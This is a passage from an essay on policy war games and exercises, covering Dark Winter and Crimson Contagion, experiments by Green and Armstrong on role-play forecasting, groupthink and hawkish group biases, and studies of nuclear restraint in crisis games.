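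They also argue that the same things that make a game influential at home make it more revealing to foreign observers. If people who can change policy take part, an observer has reason to think the government is serious. Weinberger seems to have understood this when he hid his role in Proud Prophet. A leak that the defense secretary was personally rehearsing nuclear war would have been hard to present as routine.

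After Able Archer, Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, wrote that a planned worldwide nuclear exercise, Night Train 84, could show strength of purpose or could look like "an intent for use of nuclear weapons". By the spring of 1984 some people in the government thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Notice would have helped but could not have removed the suspicion entirely because, according to the Board, the Soviets feared an attack under cover of a routine exercise. Leaving out the dummy warheads might have reassured them more.

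## Pandemic exercises: Dark Winter in 2001 and Crimson Contagion in 2019

A disease has no intentions, so an exercise about an outbreak needs no Red team. The designers set in advance how fast the hazard spreads, and the players find out whether their plans, powers and supplies can keep up. RAND has since used a similar format to rehearse an AI incident. The designers of Dark Winter, a US exercise held in June 2001, chose an unusually high rate of spread for smallpox, and the exercise helped build support for vaccinating millions of people. In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion and correctly identified much of what would soon go wrong in the federal response to COVID-19, but the government had changed very little by the time the disease arrived.

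### Thirteen days of smallpox

Dark Winter ran for two days at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Its organisers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* calls it a senior-level war game, though it was closer to a tabletop exercise.

In Dark Winter, twelve prominent people acted out a meeting of the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had chaired the Armed Services Committee, played the president. David Gergen, a former presidential adviser, played the national security adviser, James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, his old job, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a book on preparing for health emergencies, says the players were chosen because they knew how officials would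 react and because current officials would believe them afterwards.

The script of *Dark Winter*, by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, opens on 9 December 2002. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists its assumptions, which the players didn't know. Three grams of airborne virus had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Oklahoma City. Each patient would infect ten others, 30 per cent of patients would die, and the country had 12 million usable doses of vaccine.

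On the first day, the players learned of about 50 known or suspected smallpox cases. They chose ring vaccination, the method used to eradicate the disease, in which health workers isolate patients, then trace and vaccinate their contacts. They expected to need about a million doses, including some for medical and public safety staff. They decided to tell the public at once, and sent another carrier group to the Persian Gulf because the briefings included hints that Iraq was responsible.

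By day six there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. Other countries had closed their borders to Americans, and food was running short. The players argued about who could command the National Guard. When a governor defended the states' authority, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. The council still left isolation policy and the Guard to the states. Drug companies were to make six million doses within a month, and Russia gave four million.

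On day thirteen, when the exercise ended, the staff reported 16,000 cases, at least a thousand deaths and no vaccine for another four weeks. They projected 17,000 more cases in the next twelve days and a tenfold increase with each round of infection after that.

According to Lakoff, no decision available to the players could have averted the disaster, because the designers had set the supply of vaccine and the rate of spread to produce one. Whether that was a fault depends on what the exercise was for. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the purpose was to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a biological attack. But Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that later hired them, says the aim was to shock influential people in Washington, and quotes Tara O'Toole as saying it "succeeded magnificently". A bad ending is enough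 to shock people, but to teach anyone which vaccination strategy is best, the designers would have had to let some strategies work better than others. The quarrel over the National Guard was more useful, since the legal question is the same however fast smallpox spreads.

### Three infections or ten

The designers looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 to set the rate of spread. Lakoff writes that they based their model on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

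The number of people each patient infects, *R*, strongly affects the size of an outbreak. If an attack infects 3,000 people, the first generation of spread has 3,000 × *R* new cases, the second has 3,000 × *R*², and the third has 3,000 × *R*³.

| | *R* = 10 | *R* = 3 | *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First generation | 30,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Second generation | 300,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
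| Third generation | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | 24,000 |
| Total cases | 3,333,000 | 120,000 | 45,000 |
| Deaths at 30 per cent | about 1,000,000 | 36,000 | 13,500 |

The first column matches the figures that O'Toole gave the players when they asked what would happen next: three million infected and a million dead. Changing *R* from ten to three cuts the third generation to a thirty-seventh of its size. The size of the attack matters much less. Doubling it doubles every figure in the table, while doubling *R* multiplies the third generation by eight. (All three columns assume that nobody isolates or vaccinates anyone, so a real outbreak should be smaller.)

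Many scientists thought ten new infections per patient was far too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said in *Scientific American*'s *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, because they could not pass on the virus until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a modelling paper, treated two to five as plausible for historical smallpox.

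Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, assumed that each infected person would infect three others, and considered even that rate "notably higher than most historical averages". In this CDC model, the rate of spread mattered more than any other variable, and doubling it raised the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold. Starting from 100 infections, quarantine alone could stop the outbreak if officials isolated at least half of the remaining patients with a rash each day. Quarantine combined with vaccination could stop it after about 4,200 cases. At a rate of three, the Dark Winter players' choices would therefore have affected the outcome.

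The designers had a reasonable defence. Planners often prepare for the worst case, and few Americans in 2001 had much immunity because routine vaccination had ended in 1972. Smallpox also sometimes spread very easily. In 1970 a coughing patient in a German hospital infected 19 people, including one who had only walked into the lobby by mistake.

Such cases show that one patient can infect ten or more people, but not that every generation of patients will. Barrett reports that the pilgrim who brought the virus home to Yugoslavia is thought to have infected 11 people, and that the outbreak caused 174 infections in all. If those 11 had infected ten people each, and those people had done the same, the next two generations would have had 110 and 1,100 cases. The number of people each patient infected must therefore have fallen sharply within about two generations, after the government sent out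 vaccination teams.

Barrett also argues that the rate depended on more than the virus. Kosovo had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population and 71 per cent of the cases. Its mostly Albanian population had fewer and worse clinics than the rest of the country, and up to 30 per cent were unvaccinated. Even there the spread was erratic. The pilgrim infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and nobody in his household of 21. The players heard none of this. Barrett concedes that a real council would probably not have heard it either, but thinks the lessons of past outbreaks would have saved time.

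The designers could have kept their worst case and run the exercise a second time with a transmission rate of three. Modellers call this a sensitivity analysis, and *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* recommends it to find out which unknowns matter most. Officials who saw both endings would have known that the collapse depended largely on one disputed number.

### Planned and actual vaccinations

Nunn described the exercise to a House committee in July 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. According to Pitt Med, the government ordered new vaccine within a week of that briefing. The magazine had an interest in playing up its faculty's influence, and the CDC had already contracted for 40 million new doses in 2000, so the briefing probably enlarged and sped up a purchase under way. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary,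 also cited Dark Winter several times.

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme. *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006) describes a plan for health departments to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers first, initially within 30 days, then as many as 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally members of the public who asked for the vaccine. After nearly a month, the departments had given about 7,000 doses. By the end of 2003 they had vaccinated roughly 39,000 people, about 8 per cent of the first target and less than 0.4 per cent of the 10.5 million workers in the first two stages.

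The programme stalled mainly over safety. The federal government had not arranged compensation for people injured by the vaccine. Some recipients developed heart inflammation, and unions of nurses and other health workers discouraged their members from volunteering. Lane had proposed vaccinating about 40,000 responders and then only the contacts of actual patients. The country unintentionally ended up vaccinating almost exactly that many people.

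Dark Winter's influence on this policy is easy to overstate. Rose interviewed nearly twenty officials, and those at the CDC and on its vaccine advisory committee consistently linked the administration's concern to the possibility that Iraq had biological weapons. The anthrax letters of October 2001 had also made bioterrorism urgent. One senior CDC official told Rose that the White House had already decided on a programme when it consulted the committee in 2002. In June 2001 the committee had judged the risk of a smallpox attack low and recommended the vaccine only for certain laboratory workers. Its minutes from a year later recorded that the perception of risk had increased since September 2001, but no sign that the threat itself had.

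Dark Winter probably gave frightened officials a detailed picture of the attack they feared. Its hints about Iraq, which later proved unfounded, also fit a suspicion they already had.

The disputed rate mattered more for the decision to vaccinate people before an attack than for the decision to buy vaccine. Buying vaccine made sense on almost any assumption. Even at a rate of three, the CDC's modellers recommended a stockpile of 40 million doses, over three times what Dark Winter's designers assumed was usable. Vaccinating millions of people in advance was harder to justify because the vaccine occasionally kills, and the case for it is much weaker if isolation and ring vaccination can contain an outbreak once it starts.

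### Crimson Contagion's diagnosis

Crimson Contagion was a functional exercise, in which staff do their own jobs from their own operations centres, much as in a command post exercise such as Able Archer. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the participants as 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private organisations. The exercise ran from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year.

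In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists carry a new strain of H7N9 influenza out of China, and doctors in Chicago detect the first American case. The stockpiled vaccine does not match the strain. Play began 47 days after that first case, when forecasters expected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. COVID-19 had killed more Americans than the forecast by the middle of 2021, but the resemblance is a coincidence, because the exercise staff chose how severe the influenza would be.

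Crimson Contagion's most important findings concerned authority. Federal plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, but HHS could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could do both in a declared disaster. One presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead, but an older one made the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, responsible for coordination. Participants disagreed about who was in charge, and on the second day HHS and FEMA gave the White House separate briefings with different information.

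HHS also lacked the money to respond to a pandemic. Participants estimated that making vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous strain appeared. An emergency request to Congress could take two months or more to produce usable funds, and no one could say with confidence whether the Stafford Act, the law behind FEMA's disaster fund, covered a pandemic.

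HHS also found that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes, needles or medicines, and that other countries would probably keep their own supplies. Officials did not know how far they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to fill the gap. States did not know where to send their requests for equipment, and some requests got no answer. HHS refused one state its full allocation of ventilators based on its own assessment, although the state believed it already had the right to use them.

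Most of these gaps were in statutes and budgets that anyone could check, which is reassuring because HHS ran the exercise and concluded that it needed more power and money. HHS was also fairly honest about problems created by the exercise itself. It noted that states had received too little information partly because the CDC did not use all its usual systems in the exercise, and that confusion about antiviral drugs arose partly because staff had not updated a database.

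### Early 2020, item by item

HHS had a draft report on Crimson Contagion in October 2019 and completed the final version in January 2020, when most of the remedies were still recommendations. The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 that month.

| Finding in August 2019 | Action by January 2020 | Early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS leads but cannot direct other departments | None beyond practice in working with FEMA | The vice president replaced the health secretary as head of the task force in February, and FEMA took over coordination in March |
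| HHS needs over $10 billion at once | No fund | The White House asked for $2.5 billion on 24 February, and an $8.3 billion package became law on 6 March |
| Nobody knows whether the Stafford Act applies | None | The president declared a nationwide emergency under the act on 13 March |
| The country cannot make enough medical supplies | An order to estimate the cost of expanding influenza vaccine production | Hospitals reused masks, and several countries restricted exports |
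| Officials are unsure how to use the Defense Production Act | None | The president invoked it on 18 March and ordered General Motors to make ventilators on 27 March |
| States' requests go astray or meet unexplained refusals | States planned to revise their own plans | States bid against each other for equipment, and the president publicly doubted New York's request for 30,000 ventilators |

HuffPost, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, similarly reported that the administration had taken little action on many of the lessons.

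The findings on leadership and supplies closely match events, but the one on money was only half right. Congress moved much faster than HHS had feared, and most of the delay came from the White House, which did not request funds until eight weeks after the CDC learned of the outbreak. HHS had also thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely, but the president made one.

Crimson Contagion missed one of the worst early failures of the COVID-19 response. In February 2020 the CDC's test kits did not work properly, and for weeks the country could not tell how far the virus had spread. The staff started play on day 47, when doctors were already identifying cases and the health secretary had declared an emergency. They could not observe how officials would behave in the first weeks, when the evidence was thin and leaders could still tell themselves that the danger would pass. The Democratic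 majority of the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) concluded that the administration's initial actions had not reflected the severity of the crisis. Clearer legal powers for HHS would have helped, but would not have made a reluctant president act sooner.

HHS had less than five months between the exercise and the COVID-19 outbreak, too little time to build mask factories or pass a law. But the Senate committee noted that experts had warned about poor planning for decades. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, Congress had responded to an actual outbreak, Ebola, with $5.4 billion in emergency funds, some of which went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

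### Public exercises and private reports

HHS restricted its report to people who needed to know its contents, but openness has drawbacks too. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, successor to the centre that helped create Dark Winter, held an exercise called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. The exercise, which was streamed online, simulated a pandemic caused by an invented coronavirus. When COVID-19 spread a few months later, people circulated the recordings as proof that the organisers had planned it. In the scenario, though, the virus came from Brazilian pig farms, and two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus an obvious choice. Streaming the exercise gave conspiracy theorists material, but it also let anyone check those details.

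Dark Winter had several advantages over Crimson Contagion that were unrelated to accuracy. Well-known players testified about it, and officials could watch a video with pictures of dying patients. The government could carry out Dark Winter's main recommendation by buying one product, and a real biological attack followed within four months. Crimson Contagion produced a long list of recommendations to Congress, the White House and several agencies, none of which could fix the main problems alone.

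A year before the president announced the smallpox vaccination programme, CDC modellers published a much lower estimate of the disease's rate of spread than Dark Winter had used. The plan still called for 10.5 million vaccinations.

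## Experiments on role-play and group decisions

The sponsors of SIGMA, Proud Prophet and Dark Winter mostly ran each scenario once, with one set of players. When the outcome resembled later events, nobody could tell whether a second set of players would have produced it. Experimenters have since put many groups through the same situation and counted the results. Some tested whether role-players make the same choices as the real parties, and others studied how being in a group affects people's judgment.

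### Stand-ins for the real parties

Kesten Green, a business researcher in New Zealand, describes a role-play by executives at Contact Energy, an electricity company. In 1999 the government split one of Contact's competitors, the country's main power generator, into three, and the executives played the managers of the new companies. The outcome clashed so badly with their beliefs about the market that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

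*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested role-play on six real conflicts that few people would recognise, including a nurses' strike and an argument among managers over buying new steel plants. For each conflict, all participants worked from the same description and the same list of possible decisions, which contained the one the parties had actually made.

In Green's study, 290 people, mostly students, read a description of a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 addresses, mostly of game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically. Twenty-one recipients sent 99 forecasts, spending nearly forty minutes on each. Ten others replied that game theory didn't suit the problems or that the descriptions were too thin.

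The remaining 933 people, again mostly students, role-played instead of making predictions. Each read a role, such as union negotiator or finance director, before reading about the conflict. They formed groups with one player per role and improvised the dispute in character until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time and the students using their own judgment 28 per cent. Random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time on average across the six conflicts, so the students did about as well as chance.

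Critics suggested that Green had picked conflicts that don't suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. It also dropped one of the original six, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products and nobody played the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

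| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers argue over buying steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
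| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists on all eight problems. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Neither experience nor spending longer on a problem helped the game theorists. Green had asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected each method to be, and they ranked game theorists first at 50 per cent and role-players second at 40 per cent.

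With an average accuracy of 62 per cent, a single group still gets the answer wrong nearly four times in ten. Green got much better results by taking the most common decision among all the groups that played a conflict, which was right in seven of the eight. Wrong groups tend to split among several answers, which makes it easier for the right answer to be the most common. The same method gave the right answer for the game theorists in only three conflicts.

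J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School who worked with Green, therefore advises running about ten sessions. In *Role Playing* (2001), he suggests using one description of the situation for half of them and a separately written one for the rest, and adding more sessions if the answers differ. He thinks money spent on elaborate realism would usually be better spent on more cheap sessions. Very few of the historical games came near following this advice. Armstrong also counts the Pentagon's Vietnam games among the successes of role-playing, but each was a single session at best.

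Repeating a role-play can also reveal a danger that most groups avoid. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes how Armstrong used role-play to forecast a royalty negotiation between a publisher and the forecasters' institute that ran a journal. People using their own judgment put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 per cent, while 42 per cent of the role-plays ended in cancellation. The two sides did cancel, so the most common role-play result, an agreement, was the wrong forecast. But the 42 per cent would have given a negotiator good reason to take precautions.

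### Thinking about a role and playing it

Negotiators and officials are often advised to imagine the other side's point of view. If this worked as well as role-playing, an analyst would need less space, fewer people and less time. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organizational behaviour to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision.

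Role thinking, in which forecasters imagine themselves in the roles of the parties, barely helped them predict decisions in conflicts. Experts who tried it were right 31 per cent of the time and novices 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for chance. Groups of novices who took the roles and dealt with each other reached the real decision 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary expertise did no better than role thinking. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* found that 106 forecasts by experts using their own judgment were little better than 169 by novices, and that neither set was much better than guessing.

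Armstrong's explanation is that each side in a conflict reacts to the other's last move, and the uncertainty grows at every step. A person thinking through the roles alone has to guess the whole sequence, whereas two groups playing them produce it by interacting. Schelling had defended RAND's crisis games on much the same ground, and the comparison between role thinking and role-playing is the closest thing to a test of his argument.

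Taking on a role also changes how people see a situation. Green describes an experiment in which people received identical material on a legal dispute. Half had learned beforehand that they would act as lawyers for the complainant, and half for the defendant. Each half's estimate of a fair judgment favoured its own client. A student playing a striking nurse seems to acquire some of her bias within minutes, while an outsider who only tries to imagine her view does not.

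Nobody has separated these two explanations. The study of role thinking removed both the interaction and the personal stake in a role, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

### Do players need to resemble the people they play?

Bloomfield and Jones worried a great deal about how faithfully players represented their roles, but Armstrong found little evidence that casting matters much. He cites a 1977 review of political role-playing that found similar results whether the players were experts or novices, and he recommends players who are "somewhat similar" to the people they portray unless close matches are cheap.

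Green's sessions include two small checks on whether the choice of players matters. In eight of the seventeen steel-plant groups, he gave the chairman's role to a student who had come forward as a natural leader, and the finance or planning role to one who was good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the same decision as in real life, as did five of the nine randomly cast groups. For the nurses' strike, he recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and mediators. Their two groups argued for an hour and a half without settling, though most students had finished within an hour. When Green asked what would have happened if they had continued, both groups named the real outcome.

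The professionals therefore reached the same forecast as the students in a different way. That is fine for someone who only wants to know how a strike will end, but a government studying how long a crisis lasts, or what the parties do to each other during it, would have learned something different from the students than from the professionals.

Instructions may matter as much as casting. Players can be told to do what they themselves would do in the position, or what they think the real person would do. Armstrong reports that the two instructions can lead to substantially different outcomes, and that nobody knows which predicts better. He suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differ. In their Cold War Game, RAND's social scientists gave one instruction to the Soviet team and the other to the American team.

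### What the forecasting experiments can't show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. In 2005 Green could find no research except theirs that compared reasonable methods of forecasting decisions in conflicts. Much of the role-play data in Green's first paper came from Armstrong's earlier experiments. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject that paper because its findings contradicted accepted beliefs. With the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns.

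None of this makes the results wrong, but both men expected role-playing to do best, and they ran many of the sessions. An experimenter who knows the real ending can influence players through the wording of a role or an answer to a question. Armstrong accepted that this was possible and said a believer in game theory should repeat the work.

In the drug-company case, game theorists predicted correctly 84 per cent of the time and role-players 76 per cent. It was the only conflict in which role-playing did worse. There is a good reason to exclude it, since a discussion within one board doesn't simulate a conflict between parties. But Armstrong recalculated the averages without it after he had seen the results, and this almost eliminated the game theorists' lead over the students. Role-playing was more accurate on average with or without this case.

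Another problem is that Green or his colleagues wrote the list of options for six of the eight conflicts after the dispute was over, so the right answer was always on it. In a live crisis, the eventual decision may be something nobody has thought to list, and finding such possibilities is one of the main reasons to run a game. It was also sometimes debatable whether an option matched the real outcome. Green asked five people to rate the options against what had happened, and in three conflicts, including the one between Iraq and Syria, most of them thought that no option matched completely.

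Researchers also tend to choose disputes with surprising endings, which puts ordinary judgment at a disadvantage. The students predicted the Dutch artists' dispute correctly 5 per cent of the time, far below chance, because few people expected the government to give in to the artists' demands. Armstrong checked for this bias by comparing conflicts that students found easy with those they found hard. Role-playing cut errors by about half in both groups, which is reassuring but not conclusive because each group had only three conflicts.

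The most serious limit of these experiments for political-military gaming is their subject matter. Seven of the eight disputes were about jobs, business or public money. In the one international crisis, Syria agreed to release more water, which half the students and three-quarters of the game theorists had predicted without role-playing. Role-playing also seems to lose its advantage when there are many parties. Students at Washington and Lee University have staged mock presidential nominating conventions since 1908, and in the twelve contests through 1984 with opinion polls, the students and the polls each correctly picked the nominee eight times.

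None of the conflicts in the set involved an unprecedented technology. A student playing a nurse has some idea of what it is like to feel underpaid, but nobody has comparable experience of a weapon or a machine that doesn't exist yet, so players would have to get their idea of it from whoever wrote the scenario.

### Groupthink and the evidence for it

Green scored groups' decisions but didn't study how being in a group affected members' judgment. The best-known account of that effect is groupthink, which the Yale psychologist Irving Janis described in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. Janis thought a close-knit group is most likely to stop examining alternatives when it is cut off from outside opinion, under stress, and led by someone who has made his preference known. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, look down on the opponent and put pressure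 on anyone who objects.

Janis built his theory of groupthink from cases in American foreign policy. The failures he studied included the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared these with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. His most persuasive comparison is between the two Cuban cases, because many of the same men advised Kennedy both times, eighteen months apart. During the missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would argue more freely.

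Janis chose notorious failures, then searched memoirs and histories for signs of groupthink, already knowing how each case had ended. Someone who knows that an invasion failed will easily read an adviser's silence as suppressed doubt, when the adviser may simply have agreed. A fairer test would have people classify the meetings without knowing the outcomes, and would include close-knit groups that decided well. Laboratory studies of groupthink have given mixed results, and cohesion, the cause Janis stressed most, has not reliably made decisions worse.

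Vietnam shows how hard it is to diagnose groupthink. Ball and the intelligence officers had put their doubts in writing. Officials who read these objections and escalated anyway, because they feared losing South Vietnam more than the risks of escalating, had not fallen into groupthink. Janis's theory better fits the working group that left the intelligence officers' dissent out of its final report.

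### Hawkish biases in groups

Political scientists have more recently tested whether groups correct the biases that push individuals towards force. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on such biases. These biases include reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because the adversary made it, and the intentionality bias, a readiness to see another's harmful act as deliberate.

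The third is a tendency to take risks when facing losses. Suppose 600 soldiers are trapped. A commander can accept the certain loss of 400, or try a rescue with one chance in three of losing nobody and two in three of losing everyone. The expected loss is 400 either way, yet people offered such a choice tend to gamble. A leader whose war is going badly is in a similar position, and may escalate to avoid admitting the loss.

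Kertzer and his colleagues compared individuals with groups that decided jointly and groups in which a leader had the final say. The groups were as biased as the individuals, even though a member might notice a mistake and having to explain a choice to others might make people more careful. The group's structure made no significant difference. Diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones, but were slightly more likely to fail to agree.

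In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, a co-author of the research, said it challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea" for poor decisions. Joshua Kertzer applied the finding to Ukraine. Russia's invasion had gone worse than Vladimir Putin expected, which might make him willing to take more military risks, and Kertzer thought discussion with advisers was unlikely to reduce that willingness.

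These experiments can establish causes better than Janis could, because the researchers decided who worked alone and who worked in a group. They are less informative about groupthink itself, which concerns colleagues with shared loyalties and careers at stake, not people who meet for an experiment. The results still undermine the assumption that a game produces better judgments than an analyst simply because several people played it. They are also compatible with Green's findings, because a group that shares the real decision-makers' biases may predict their decisions well.

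Real advisers, however, are not interchangeable. In a talk announced by the University of Michigan (2022), Kertzer described a data set of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish each of the 1,073 participants was and argued that advisers' leanings shape what the state does, even though the president decides. If so, a game's result should depend on who plays, and the wrong players would mislead the sponsor however well they argued.

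### Officials who didn't push the button

Most records of real discussions about using nuclear weapons are secret, so Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 to study why players held back from using them. Many of the games had senior officials or officers as players. According to *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a Belfer Center notice for one of his talks, Pauly wanted evidence on officials because surveys measure the views of the public, which doesn't decide whether to use the bomb.

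Game files are useful for studying why players held back from using nuclear weapons, because players often had to explain their choices afterwards and censors tended to black out the capabilities of weapons but leave the discussion. Pauly searched the files for five kinds of reason. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, doubt that nuclear weapons would be of practical use in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Players raised ethics in three games at most, and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

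The low count for ethics fits poorly with Emery's view that moral intuitions restrained the players in RAND's social science game, but it doesn't refute him, since he thought those intuitions influenced players without being argued explicitly. Pauly's method measures what players were willing to say, and officials explaining themselves to generals and colleagues may also prefer reasons that sound hard-headed.

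Ludvik, a security scholar in Prague, thought about a quarter of Pauly's classifications were debatable. He also wanted to know more about the scenarios, because restraint is only puzzling if the players had some reason to use nuclear weapons. One of the 26 games dealt with a crisis in Poland. NATO did not intervene in the real crises in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and a game in which it also stayed out would reveal little about nuclear restraint.

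In at least one game, the designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the players acting for the United States still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter another attack.

Pauly also found that these officials and experts were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This conflicts with Armstrong's advice that casting isn't critical, though both may be right about their own material. A student knows roughly what a pay dispute is about, but most undergraduates haven't thought about retaliation the way someone who has worked on nuclear plans has. The games and their rules weren't identical, however, so the scenario or the staff may explain part of the gap.

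The great strength of Pauly's files as evidence about real leaders is that some of the players held, or later held, the jobs in question. McGeorge Bundy advised two presidents through crises in which nuclear use was possible. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is about how the games felt, and it doesn't show that a player who refuses to launch in a game would refuse in a war. Very few of the players would have had that decision to make.

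### One crisis, 115 teams

Pauly could not change the games he studied. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the International Crisis Wargame, which kept one crisis fixed and varied a single feature. The game ran at eleven locations, including the Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Argentina and online, with 580 players in 115 teams. Over half the players called themselves senior professionals, 71 per cent were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. The online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

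Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its equally strong neighbour, "Other State", also had nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region of Our State and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. After discussing each crisis, the team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions and explaining its aims. The players then answered a survey individually. The exercise took about three hours.

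The experiment varied the teams' hacking abilities and vulnerabilities by assigning them cards at random. Some teams learned that they could break into Other State's nuclear command system and probably stop it from launching. Others learned that Other State could do this to them. A third group had both the ability and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

People have long feared that a state worried about losing control of its weapons will fire them first. The results from the teams that played this game did not support that fear. All figures in the table are percentages of teams.

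| Condition | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Hacked the enemy's nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41 | 82 | 21 |
| Weapon and weakness | 38 | 92 | 11 |
| Weakness only | 28 | just over 30, together with the row below | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | see above | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only about nine did, and all of them had the hacking weapon. If the weapon made no difference and each condition had about the same number of teams, the chance that all nine would be in the two conditions with the weapon is less than one in 200. But the gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

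Teams with only the weakness were often more cautious, and several players explained that they weren't sure their own weapons would work. More worryingly, some teams responded by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to an automatic system. One team planned to let junior commanders retaliate after a successful hack, even without any other attack, and to tell Other State about this plan.

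Schneider and her colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence. Part of that confidence came from the card, which told teams that the cyber weapon was very likely to succeed. The researchers deliberately made the weapon unrealistically strong so that a finding of no effect would be informative. The better evidence of overconfidence is that nearly a third of the teams that were not given the weapon still included it in their plans.

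Green's results show a weakness in this design. The teams had no live opponent and no control team, and the second crisis began the same way whatever they had done in the first. The researchers needed this uniformity to compare 115 teams directly, but it removed the exchange of moves that Green and Armstrong credit for the accuracy of role-playing. The game therefore measures what a cabinet would order at one moment, not how a crisis would develop. A player on the other side might have met a cyber attack with a nuclear launch, or with an offer to talk. Many teams wrote conditional plans, which Schneider and her colleagues found somewhat reassuring because it suggests the teams were thinking beyond a single move.

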